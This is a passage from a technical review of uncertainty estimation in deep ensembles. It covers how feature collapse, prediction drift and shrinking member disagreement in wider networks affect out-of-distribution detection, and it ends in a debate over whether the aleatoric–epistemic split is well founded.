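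Classification training encourages this loss of information. Cross-entropy rewards features that separate the known classes, but not the preservation of other differences between inputs. Late in training, networks often undergo neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class move towards a single point. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects neural collapse to feature collapse and notes that neural collapse can also occur in intermediate layers.

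A better measure of uncertainty in the last layer can't restore the missing information. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrated this with two crescent-shaped clusters. An ordinary softmax classifier made confident predictions everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. Replacing its last layer with a Gaussian process should have made uncertainty rise with distance from the data, but with features from an ordinary network, predictions far from the data were still confident. Uncertainty rose there only when the researchers restricted the network so that it better preserved distances between inputs.

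Feature collapse makes an ensemble confidently unanimous only when every member maps the input to features typical of the same class. This is most likely when the members discard the same information, for example because colour or background never helped to separate the training classes.

### Hesitant unanimity

Members can also agree because they are all unsure. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's predictions often drift towards one constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that is the share of each class in the training labels. If 70% of the training photographs show harmless moles, 20% eczema and 10% melanoma, the predictions drift towards 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

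Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes and product reviews by new users. They trained a simple model to tell each set of test inputs from the training data, and measured the shift by how well this model did. Across the datasets, network designs and training losses, predictions were generally closer to the constant when the shift was larger.

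Their explanation is that trained layers respond mainly to a few combinations of features that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input's features fit those combinations less well, so the signal from the input weakens in the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the layers' constants, called biases. When the researchers set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They also proved that the signal can fade this way in a simplified class of deep ReLU networks.

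The best constant prediction depends on the training labels and the loss, not on the random starting weights, so all ensemble members should drift towards the same prediction. In the example above, each member's prediction would have an entropy of about 0.80 nats, and the mutual information would be zero. Ensemble entropy could still flag the input, as it often did in the ImageNet tests by Xia and Bouganis.

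The drift leads to cautious predictions only when the classes are reasonably balanced. If 98% of the training photographs showed harmless moles, the members' predictions would drift towards a 98% probability of "harmless". The entropy of those predictions would be 0.10 nats, so an unfamiliar input would receive a confident and unanimous diagnosis.

The best constant also depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. For a choice made without seeing the input, the expected reward is −3.5 for each of the ten classes, so abstaining is the best constant choice. The network abstained more often as the pictures became noisier.

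This finding is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the two concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its direction. In most of Kang and colleagues' tests, the content or appearance of the input changes while its values stay in the normal range. Suppose a two-class network without biases gives a noisy picture a logit difference of 0.2, and so a top probability of 0.55. Multiplying the picture by 50 would raise the difference to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The network's confidence can therefore be low for every valid picture in that direction and still be very high far outside the valid range.

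Exceptions also occur within the valid range. On digits deliberately altered to fool a network, predictions moved away from the constant, and the features grew instead of shrinking. The same happened when researchers added speckled noise to photographs of faces and asked networks to predict the people's ages. The predictions rose with the noise, perhaps because the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the faces had the expected effect.

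The trend describes averages over whole test sets, so individual inputs can still get confident predictions. Most of the tests also used familiar classes in a new style, which is a smaller shift than giving a skin-disease app a photo of a carpet. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice may have exaggerated the drift.

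### How often each pattern occurs

The later paper by Kristiadi and colleagues includes direct measurements for deep ensembles. The table gives the average top probability of the ensemble's combined prediction and the FPR@95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar.

| Training data | OOD images | Average top probability | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 74.1% | 21.4% |
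| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 71.7% | 11.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 99.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 65.6% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 73.9% | 86.0% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| House numbers | Scenes | 56.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | Uniform noise | 48.1% | 3.8% |

The digit ensemble was more confident about noise than about real digits, with an average top probability of 99.9% on noise and 99.1% on digits. An average can reach 99.9% only if nearly all the members give nearly all their probability to the same class. Mutual information can't exceed the ensemble's entropy, so with ten classes it could have averaged at most about 0.01 nats on the noise images, however many members the ensemble had.

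The other rows are harder to interpret because an average probability of 60% could come from five members that each give 60%, or from three members that are certain of one class and two that are certain of another. FPR@95 gives a rough upper limit on how often all members agree confidently, because such predictions would usually pass the threshold. On images of real objects, that limit is about 20% for the digit and house-number ensembles. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, it is 50% on scenes and 58% on the similar classes of CIFAR-100.

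Comparing an ensemble with a single network gives some evidence of whether the members really disagree, because averaging reduces the top probability only when members favour different classes. On CIFAR-10 pictures, a single network trained on house numbers had an average top probability of 70.4%, compared with 57.2% for the ensemble, so the members probably often chose different classes. On noise, the single network trained on digits averaged 100.0% and the ensemble 99.9%, so the members can have disagreed very little.

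The CIFAR-10 ensemble did worse on noise than a single network, which had an average top probability of 64.7% and an FPR@95 of 26.2%. Averaging can't make an ensemble more confident than its average member, so its members must, on average, have been more confident about noise than the single network tested. Networks from separate training runs can evidently respond very differently to the same noise, and an ensemble may contain several overconfident ones.

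The type of noise also matters. Hein and colleagues trained a digit network with the same basic design as the one Kristiadi and colleagues later tested, but blurred their noise and adjusted its contrast. Their network's average top probability on this noise was 46%, compared with 100% for Kristiadi and colleagues' network on uniform noise. When Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to each noise image that would raise their network's confidence, the average rose to 100%.

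Results for larger sets of classes are just as mixed. In *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018), the ImageNet network Inception-v4 had low confidence on random noise, giving its top class, "kite", an average probability of only 8%. But *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) tested ODIN, a detector that uses a single network's adjusted softmax probabilities, on 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures. ODIN detected every handwritten digit but none of the random noise images.

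Because of such gaps, *In or Out?* (2023) recommends testing ImageNet detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial images as well as on photographs. A detector fails one of these tests if its error rate is above 10%. Some detectors passed most single-colour images but failed completely on black ones, which a camera could produce with its lens covered.

Overall, ensembles still usually detect OOD inputs better than single networks. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) averaged FPR@95, where lower is better, over six OOD sets, including artificial noise, for each of five image datasets. The ensemble had a lower average than the single network on all five, including 32.3% against 52.4% for CIFAR-10 and 73.3% against 81.0% for CIFAR-100.

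The same paper's results on text varied more. For a classifier of questions, an ensemble reduced FPR@95 from 96.3% to 24.2%. For a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, FPR@95 was 100% for both the single network and the ensemble, so neither rejected any of the unfamiliar text. The members may still have been unsure about that text, because some film reviews are ambiguous, and a threshold low enough to accept 95% of them could also accept hesitant predictions about unrelated sentences.

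## Why does disagreement shrink in larger networks?

In most experiments, ensemble members disagree less as the networks get larger, an effect called epistemic collapse. This is surprising because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. Some of the drop is reasonable, because larger networks often make better predictions. It becomes a problem when members also stop disagreeing about inputs unlike their training data.

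### Where the collapse appears

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks with two hidden layers. They varied the number of units per layer (the width) and the number of training pictures. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and rise with more units. On handwritten digits, it fell with more data but also with more units. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few pictures, where they expected the highest values. This region is the "hole" of the title. The wide networks were somewhat more accurate than the narrow ones, so a failure to learn does not explain the low values.

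Fellaji and Pennerath then used the CIFAR-10 ensembles to detect photographs of house numbers. Detection worked well for wide networks with plenty of data. But in two regions the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the ensembles disagreed less about house numbers than about familiar pictures. One region was the hole, and the other, which Fellaji and Pennerath don't explain, contained narrow networks trained on many pictures. The digit ensembles disagreed more on average about pictures of clothing than about digits at every size, although the gap narrowed as the networks widened.

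The training schedule may explain part of the low disagreement. Every CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 passes through its data, so networks trained on fewer images probably also had fewer weight updates. Some may have stopped training before their predictions became confident, and ensemble members can't disagree strongly without confident predictions.

The effect of width is more general. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested deep ensembles and two other methods and found that larger networks had lower mutual information at every training-set size. They argue that this happens because ensemble members are poor substitutes for samples from the Bayesian posterior, not because mutual information is a flawed measure.

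The expectation that disagreement should rise with size also depends on treating a small model as a large one with some weights held fixed, and on assuming that the prior over the remaining weights is the same in both. Standard initialisation breaks this assumption. It gives wider layers smaller random weights so that the sums they compute don't grow, and doubling a layer's width divides the typical weight by about 1.4. A wider network may therefore not start with a broader range of functions than a narrow one. This could explain why disagreement doesn't rise, but not why it falls.

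### Why ensembles of ensembles agree

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch explains this drop in disagreement by starting with a simpler case. Suppose you train many networks, divide them into groups of $M$, and treat each group's averaged prediction as one member of a larger ensemble. As $M$ grows, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks the training procedure could produce. The groups therefore make nearly the same prediction, even if the networks inside them disagree as much as ever.

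The disagreement has moved from between the groups to within them. Let $p$ be one network's prediction, $q$ one group's average and $\bar p$ the average over everything, and let a line over an entropy mean its average. Adding and subtracting $\overline{H(q)}$ splits the mutual information in two:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}}_{\text{all networks}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(q)}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\overline{H(q)} - \overline{H(p)}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

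When every $q$ is close to $\bar p$, the first term on the right is close to zero. For example, suppose half of all possible networks give a picture a 0.99 probability of melanoma and the other half give it 0.01. With a very large number of groups, the two parts are:

| Networks per group | Between groups (nats) | Within groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
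| 12 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He treated them first as 24 separate members, then as 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers clustered at smaller values, and its AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined. The decline was modest, but he notes that differences of this size can separate the best detectors from basic ones.

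The networks and their overall average were the same in every grouping, so ensemble entropy was also the same. A detector that used ensemble entropy would have been unaffected by the grouping.

Regrouping a fixed set of networks into larger groups also leaves fewer groups, which separately lowers the measured disagreement. Two groups show only about half the disagreement that many groups of the same size would. In the melanoma example, going from 24 single networks to two groups of 12 would reduce average mutual information from 0.62 to 0.02. With many groups of 12, it would be 0.04, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.02 comes entirely from having only two groups.

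A smaller experiment by Kirsch avoids this complication. He fitted a curve to four data points with ten groups of networks, then increased each group from 1 to 64 networks while keeping the number of groups fixed. Disagreement still fell, including in the gaps between the data points. Disagreement among ten random forests also fell as he added trees to each one, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

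### Does a wide network average internally?

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like an ensemble of smaller ones. Each unit adds up signals from many units in the previous layer, and many image classifiers also average their features across the image. If these operations average out differences between a network's parts, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members should agree more as the networks get wider.

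He found, as expected, that disagreement shrank with width in ensembles of ten digit classifiers. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many units in each. From narrowest to widest, average mutual information on images of clothing fell from 0.228 to 0.110 nats, while accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%.

Kirsch looked for smaller models inside a wide one by taking one network, 64 times the base width, from an ensemble and training ten masks for it. Each mask kept some rows and columns of the network's weight matrices and removed the rest, without changing the remaining weights. The training rewarded masks for differing from one another and for producing sub-models that still classified the training digits well.

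The ten sub-models disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. They detected clothing almost as well as an ensemble of narrower networks when the signal was mutual information, but less well than the single network they came from when it was entropy.

He also divided large ImageNet classifiers into parts without training any masks. These classifiers compute features for each tile of a grid over the picture, then average them across tiles. Without the averaging, each tile or group of tiles gives a separate prediction. On new photographs of familiar classes, disagreement between the tiles in some cases identified likely mistakes better than the original model's entropy did, but the results varied with the model and the measure. Tiles can also disagree because they cover different parts of a picture, with the dog in one and the sofa in another.

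Kirsch says that these results are consistent with internal averaging but don't prove that it causes the collapse. Extracting ten different sub-models from a network's weights doesn't show that the full network's prediction resembles their average, and the search for masks was designed to favour variety.

### The infinite-width limit

Kirsch cites the theory of infinitely wide networks as support. He says that such networks all converge to the same function whatever their random starting weights, so their disagreement vanishes, though he calls the link to internal averaging speculative. But for networks with standard initialisation, the theory gives a different result.

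Making a layer wider doesn't by itself average the randomness away, because of how each unit weights its inputs. Suppose a unit receives $n$ independent signals, each with a variance of 1 across random starts. If the unit averaged them, each signal would have a weight of $1/n$ and the result would have a variance of $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$, which approaches zero as the layer widens. But standard random weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the variance is $n \times 1/n = 1$ at any width.

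Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out how much of this randomness remains after training with a squared loss and a small learning rate. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves, and the prediction changes almost linearly with the weights. A function called the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x, x')$, describes how much training on one input changes the prediction for another. With a single training example $x_1$ and its target value $y$, the trained network's prediction for a new input $x_*$ is

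$$f(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + r\,\big(y - f_0(x_1)\big), \qquad r = \frac{\Theta(x_*, x_1)}{\Theta(x_1, x_1)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the network's output before training. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start, so all members share $r$. But $f_0$ is random and differs between members.

At the training example $x_1$, $r$ is 1 and every member predicts $y$. At an input that training on $x_1$ doesn't affect, $r$ is 0 and each member keeps its random starting output. For an input between these extremes, suppose $r$ is 0.4 and the starting outputs there and at $x_1$ each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance across the trained members is then $1 - 2(0.4)(0.5) + 0.4^2 = 0.76$, however wide the networks are.

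Lee and colleagues checked the theory with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The spread of the networks' predictions was clearly above zero and matched the calculated spread throughout training, though it did not match a Bayesian posterior.

The spread does vanish if every member starts with an output of zero, because the $f_0$ terms disappear. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied such models, with fixed random features and a trained last layer that starts at zero. As these models widen, they all approach the same function. The variance between them equals the expected squared gap between one model and its infinitely wide version. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement in such an ensemble measures how much extra width would change the prediction, which is not a conventional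 measure of uncertainty.

Some decline with width is expected even under standard initialisation. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* points out that the kernel also varies between random starts when width is finite. The disagreement this causes fades as networks widen, while the disagreement from $f_0$ remains. Kirsch's digit classifiers may show this pattern. Their mutual information on clothing was 0.110 nats at 32 times the base width, 0.114 at 64 times and 0.110 at 128 times, so it seems to have levelled off well above zero. However, he trained them with cross-entropy and the theory's exact results are for squared loss, so this isn't a direct test.

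### Confident members leave little room for disagreement

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that the formula for mutual information also contributes to the collapse. In a finite ensemble, some combinations of mean member entropy and mutual information are impossible, whatever the members predict.

For example, if five members each assign probability 1 to one of two classes, their mean member entropy is zero and their mutual information can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats. An intermediate value requires at least one member to split its probability between the classes, which raises the mean member entropy.

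For two classes, Christensen and colleagues proved that mean member entropy is lowest for a given ensemble entropy when at most one member is uncertain and all the others are certain. They have not proved this for more classes, but simulations support it. A single member dividing its probability between two classes has an entropy of at most ln 2, so it adds at most $\ln 2 / M$ to the average over $M$ members. The impossible combinations therefore all have a mean member entropy at or below this value, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten.

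This limits the epistemic share, which is mutual information divided by ensemble entropy. In the table, four members give a mole probability 1 of being harmless, and the fifth gives melanoma probability $s$. In every row but the first, the share is the highest that any five members could have at the same ensemble entropy.

| $s$ | Mean member entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Epistemic share |
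|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |

When $s$ is small, the mutual information (the epistemic part) is about $(s/M)\ln M$, and the mean member entropy (the aleatoric part) is about $(s/M)(1 + \ln(1/s))$. Both go to zero as $s$ shrinks, but the mean member entropy does so more slowly because $\ln(1/s)$ grows. With five members and two classes, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the averaged prediction gives one class a probability above about 93%.

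Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so more of their predictions fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As the networks grew, mean member entropy and mutual information both fell, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest.

Adding members relaxes the limit, because one member of a large ensemble can confidently disagree with the rest without moving the average far. The epistemic share rose as Christensen and colleagues added members, partly because small ensembles tend to underestimate disagreement. After a correction for this bias, average mutual information was mostly flat.

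The limit applies only when the averaged prediction is confident. If five large networks were each certain of a label for a photograph of a carpet but split three to two, the averaged prediction would not be confident, and the mutual information would be 0.67 nats. The limit therefore can't explain why large networks stop contradicting one another. Christensen and colleagues also say that the limit is not the only cause of the collapse.

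### Collapse without larger networks

Ensemble members can stop disagreeing with more training, even when their size stays the same. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, trained ensembles of eight small networks on a simulated problem with a hidden coin toss. The toss set the probability of a positive label to 0.9 or 0.1, and the data didn't reveal which. The best prediction was therefore 0.5, which every network eventually learned to give. Their disagreement, measured as mutual information, fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The true mutual information between the toss and the label was 0.368 nats throughout.

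These networks agreed because they had all learned the best available prediction, even though it left out something they could have learned from different data. If larger networks come closer to the best prediction than small ones, their disagreement could shrink for the same reason.

A network's design can also make ensemble members agree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports very low disagreement among ordinary-sized graph networks, which process data about connected items such as road sensors. Members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they still agreed on shifted data where their errors had grown. The paper links this partly to smoothing. Graph networks typically combine each item's features with those of its neighbours, which could remove differences between members, much as Kirsch suggests wide layers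 do.

### Smaller scores can still rank inputs correctly

Mutual information can fall without becoming a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs. Detection gets worse only if disagreement on unfamiliar inputs shrinks in a way that makes their scores overlap more with those of familiar ones.

In Kirsch's digit classifiers, disagreement fell faster on familiar inputs:

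| Width, relative to narrowest | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The average score for clothing was about six times the average for digits in the narrowest networks and more than eleven times in the widest. As width increased, the difference between the two averages fell by nearly half, but detection improved slightly. Ensemble entropy was slightly better than this score for detection at every width.

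Christensen and colleagues also found that detection improved with network size when they trained on all but three classes of each dataset and used those three as OOD inputs. However, mean member entropy often detected these inputs better than mutual information did, as in Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet tests. Fellaji and Pennerath's below-chance results are the main evidence that collapse can harm detection, and wide networks produced them only when training data was scarce.

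Disagreement declines gradually in much larger models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement by how much averaging the members' log probabilities reduced their loss. Disagreement was roughly proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. Models ten times larger would therefore have 17% to 37% less disagreement. Mutual information showed a similar trend.

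The avoidable error left after averaging fell faster than disagreement in all six families they fitted. Disagreement therefore made up a growing share of the members' total avoidable error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss. On this evidence, part of the collapse of disagreement in language models reflects better predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found that uncertainty changes predictably with model size and data size, for both familiar and OOD inputs. They concluded that the usual amounts of training data don't make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

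Even when the ranking of inputs stays the same, a user who switches to an ensemble of larger networks has to choose a new threshold. The average score for clothing was above 0.15 nats in Kirsch's narrowest networks but below it in his widest, so with a threshold of 0.15, many pictures flagged by the narrowest networks would pass as familiar in the widest.

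## Is the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty well founded?

The fall of disagreement in larger networks matters only if mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. Critics dispute that it does. Some argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is itself unclear. Others argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty even if the distinction holds. Critics also object that, in practice, an ensemble's estimates of the two nearly duplicate each other and miss any error that all the members share.

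### What counts as irreducible

Suppose half of all moles that look a certain way in a photograph are malignant. For a classifier given only the photograph, the entropy of 0.69 nats is aleatoric, because more training photographs won't reduce it. Suppose the developers then add an input for whether the mole has grown in the past year. If 90% of the growing moles and 10% of the stable ones are malignant, and the two groups are equally common, the average entropy falls to 0.33 nats. The new input therefore removes 0.37 nats that had seemed irreducible.

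Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate how aleatoric uncertainty depends on the chosen features with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely on two. They add that extra features usually increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in a 2009 paper on structural safety, *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?*, that the two terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

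Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model class. Suppose a classifier must draw a rectangle and label everything inside it positive. If the sides have to be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the training data may agree about a new point. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, some that fit the same data may contain the point and others may not, which creates epistemic uncertainty about it.

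*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that the split depends on the model for most practical problems. A die roll is predictable given enough detail about the throw, so it is random only for models that leave the detail out. But some randomness in fundamental physics is part of the theory itself, and a richer model would not remove it. The word "aleatoric" covers both cases. For a photograph classifier, the randomness is nearly always the kind that depends on the model.

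One reply is that a distinction can depend on the setting and still be useful. Once developers have fixed the features, model class and data source, they can ask which uncertainty more data would remove. *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026) defends the split. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) write in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that defenders of the split blame the difficulties on the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

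This reply is weaker for out-of-distribution detection, where the setting may change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias only if nobody swaps the coin between tosses and no new outcome becomes possible. A disease missing from the classifier's list is such a new outcome.

### More data from where?

Suppose every training photograph shows an adult. A mark found only on children is either always malignant or always harmless, and both possibilities seem equally likely. The uncertainty about whether a child's mark is malignant is then 0.69 nats. A million more photographs of adults wouldn't reduce it, but a biopsy of one child's mark would remove it.

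Young used a problem of this form to prove that two common views of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. On the first view, epistemic uncertainty is mutual information. On the second, it is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In the example, the mutual information between the unknown fact and the child's diagnosis is 0.69 nats, so all the uncertainty is epistemic on the first view. None of it is epistemic on the second view, because the training data come only from adults. The uncertainty can't be aleatoric either, since anyone who knew the fact would have no uncertainty left.

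Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove. The boundary between them is gradual. If one training photograph in 1,000 shows a child with the mark, the average mutual information is 0.63 nats after 100 photographs, 0.25 after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000.

More training data can even increase the mutual information. In one of Young's Gaussian-process examples, increasing the number of observations inside the training range from 2 to 32 raised the mutual information at a point outside that range from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

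A defender of the split could say that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, from any source. Young answers that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on the source of the data. Young adds that many systems still rely on the narrower meaning, for example by collecting more data of the same kind when epistemic uncertainty is high.

For OOD detection, this contradiction is a bigger problem for the textbook definition than for mutual information. A detector should flag the child's photograph, and the true mutual information for that photograph is high. But an ensemble may not reproduce the true value. In Young's simulation, described in the previous section, the members' disagreement fell almost to zero while the true mutual information stayed at 0.368 nats.

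### Two words for seven quantities

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two words can't cover everything researchers want to measure. They found at least seven distinct quantities behind the two labels:

| Label | Quantity | Why it can differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the prediction after unlimited training data | The model may never match the true probabilities |
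| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that produced the training data | The training data may differ from what the model has to predict |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that produces the test data | The test labels may be imperfect |
| Aleatoric | Mean member entropy | It is an estimate from limited data |
| Epistemic | Fall in the prediction's entropy after unlimited further data | It depends on which data arrive |
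| Epistemic | Entropy of the distribution over the model's parameters | Many parameter settings give the same predictions |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | It is an estimate from limited data |

For example, suppose a mole is malignant exactly when it has one of two features but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. The labels then have no randomness. But however much data it has, a linear classifier can do no better than give every mole a probability of 0.5. Both the classifier's long-run entropy, which is 0.69 nats, and the entropy of the process that produced the labels, which is zero, are called "aleatoric uncertainty".

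The confusion has affected expectations about OOD detection. Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise Kendall and Gal's influential 2017 claim that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs outside the training data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. The claim is often false if "aleatoric uncertainty" refers to the average entropy of the members' predictions. In Xia and Bouganis's ImageNet tests, this average entropy rose on unfamiliar pictures and detected them better than mutual information did.

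Whether the same quantity counts as aleatoric or epistemic can even depend on how the ensemble will be used. Alamri and colleagues compare a developer who will deploy one randomly chosen member with one who will deploy the whole ensemble. Suppose five members give melanoma probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, so that the ensemble entropy is 0.67 nats. For the developer deploying one member, 0.62 nats of this is epistemic, because it reflects doubt about which member to use. The developer deploying the whole ensemble doesn't have to choose a member, so all 0.67 nats conventionally count as aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula is inherently epistemic.

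### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two labels with a calculation based on the decision that someone has to make. Let $\ell(a, z)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty of a prediction $p$ is the expected loss of the best available action, calculated with the model's own probabilities:

$$h[p] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\,[\ell(a, z)]$$

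If the action is to state a probability for each class and the loss is log loss, the best action is to state $p$ itself, and $h[p]$ is the entropy of $p$. If the action is to state a single number and the loss is squared error, the best action is to state the mean of $p$, and $h[p]$ is the variance. Entropy and variance therefore suit different decisions.

Another measure could be based on a clinic's decision. Suppose a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, a missed melanoma has a loss of 10, and correct decisions have no loss. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, the expected loss is $1 - p$ for a biopsy and $10p$ for sending the patient home.

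| Probability of melanoma | Best action | Uncertainty for this decision | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Send home | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | Send home | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | Biopsy | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | Biopsy | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The decision is hardest at a probability of about 9%, because the two actions then have nearly equal expected losses. A biopsy is clearly the better choice at 50%, even though entropy is highest there.

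The reducible part is the expected fall in this uncertainty as data arrive:

$$\text{reducible part} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]$$

Here $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ examples and $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited data. Calculating it requires a loss, a learning method and a plan for collecting data. Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead.

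On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in entropy, and often a poor one. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on simple models that allowed exact Bayesian inference and found large errors when there were few observations. It better estimated how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They suggest this explains mutual information's success in active learning, where only the next few labels matter.

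The decision-based approach clarifies the terms but doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since $h[p]$ still depends on the model's own probabilities. If the classifier assigns a 0.99 probability of melanoma to a photograph of a carpet, the best action under those probabilities is a biopsy, with an uncertainty of only 0.01. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust a model, and that developers need to test predictions against outside evidence.

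### Ignorance or conflict?

Even people who accept the distinction may doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues listed properties that a good measure should have and argued that mutual information lacks three of them. The properties concern a second-order distribution, such as a distribution over a coin's probability of heads.

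- **Ignorance:** epistemic uncertainty is highest when belief is uniform, meaning spread evenly over all possible chances.
- **Spread:** epistemic uncertainty increases when belief spreads out around the same average. A weaker version requires only that it not decrease.
- **Location:** epistemic uncertainty stays the same when belief shifts up or down without changing its spread.

The table gives the usual measures for several beliefs about a coin, in nats:

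| Belief about the chance of heads | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |
| Uniform from 0.6 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.047 |

The second row is meant to describe someone who knows nothing about the coin, yet most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric under this measure. The third row describes someone who knows that the coin always lands the same way, but not which way. This person knows more about the coin, yet the mutual information is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

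For ensembles, this is again the problem of members that all make similarly uncertain predictions. Together they may give little indication of the correct answer, but their mutual information stays low because they agree with each other.

### Are the axioms compelling?

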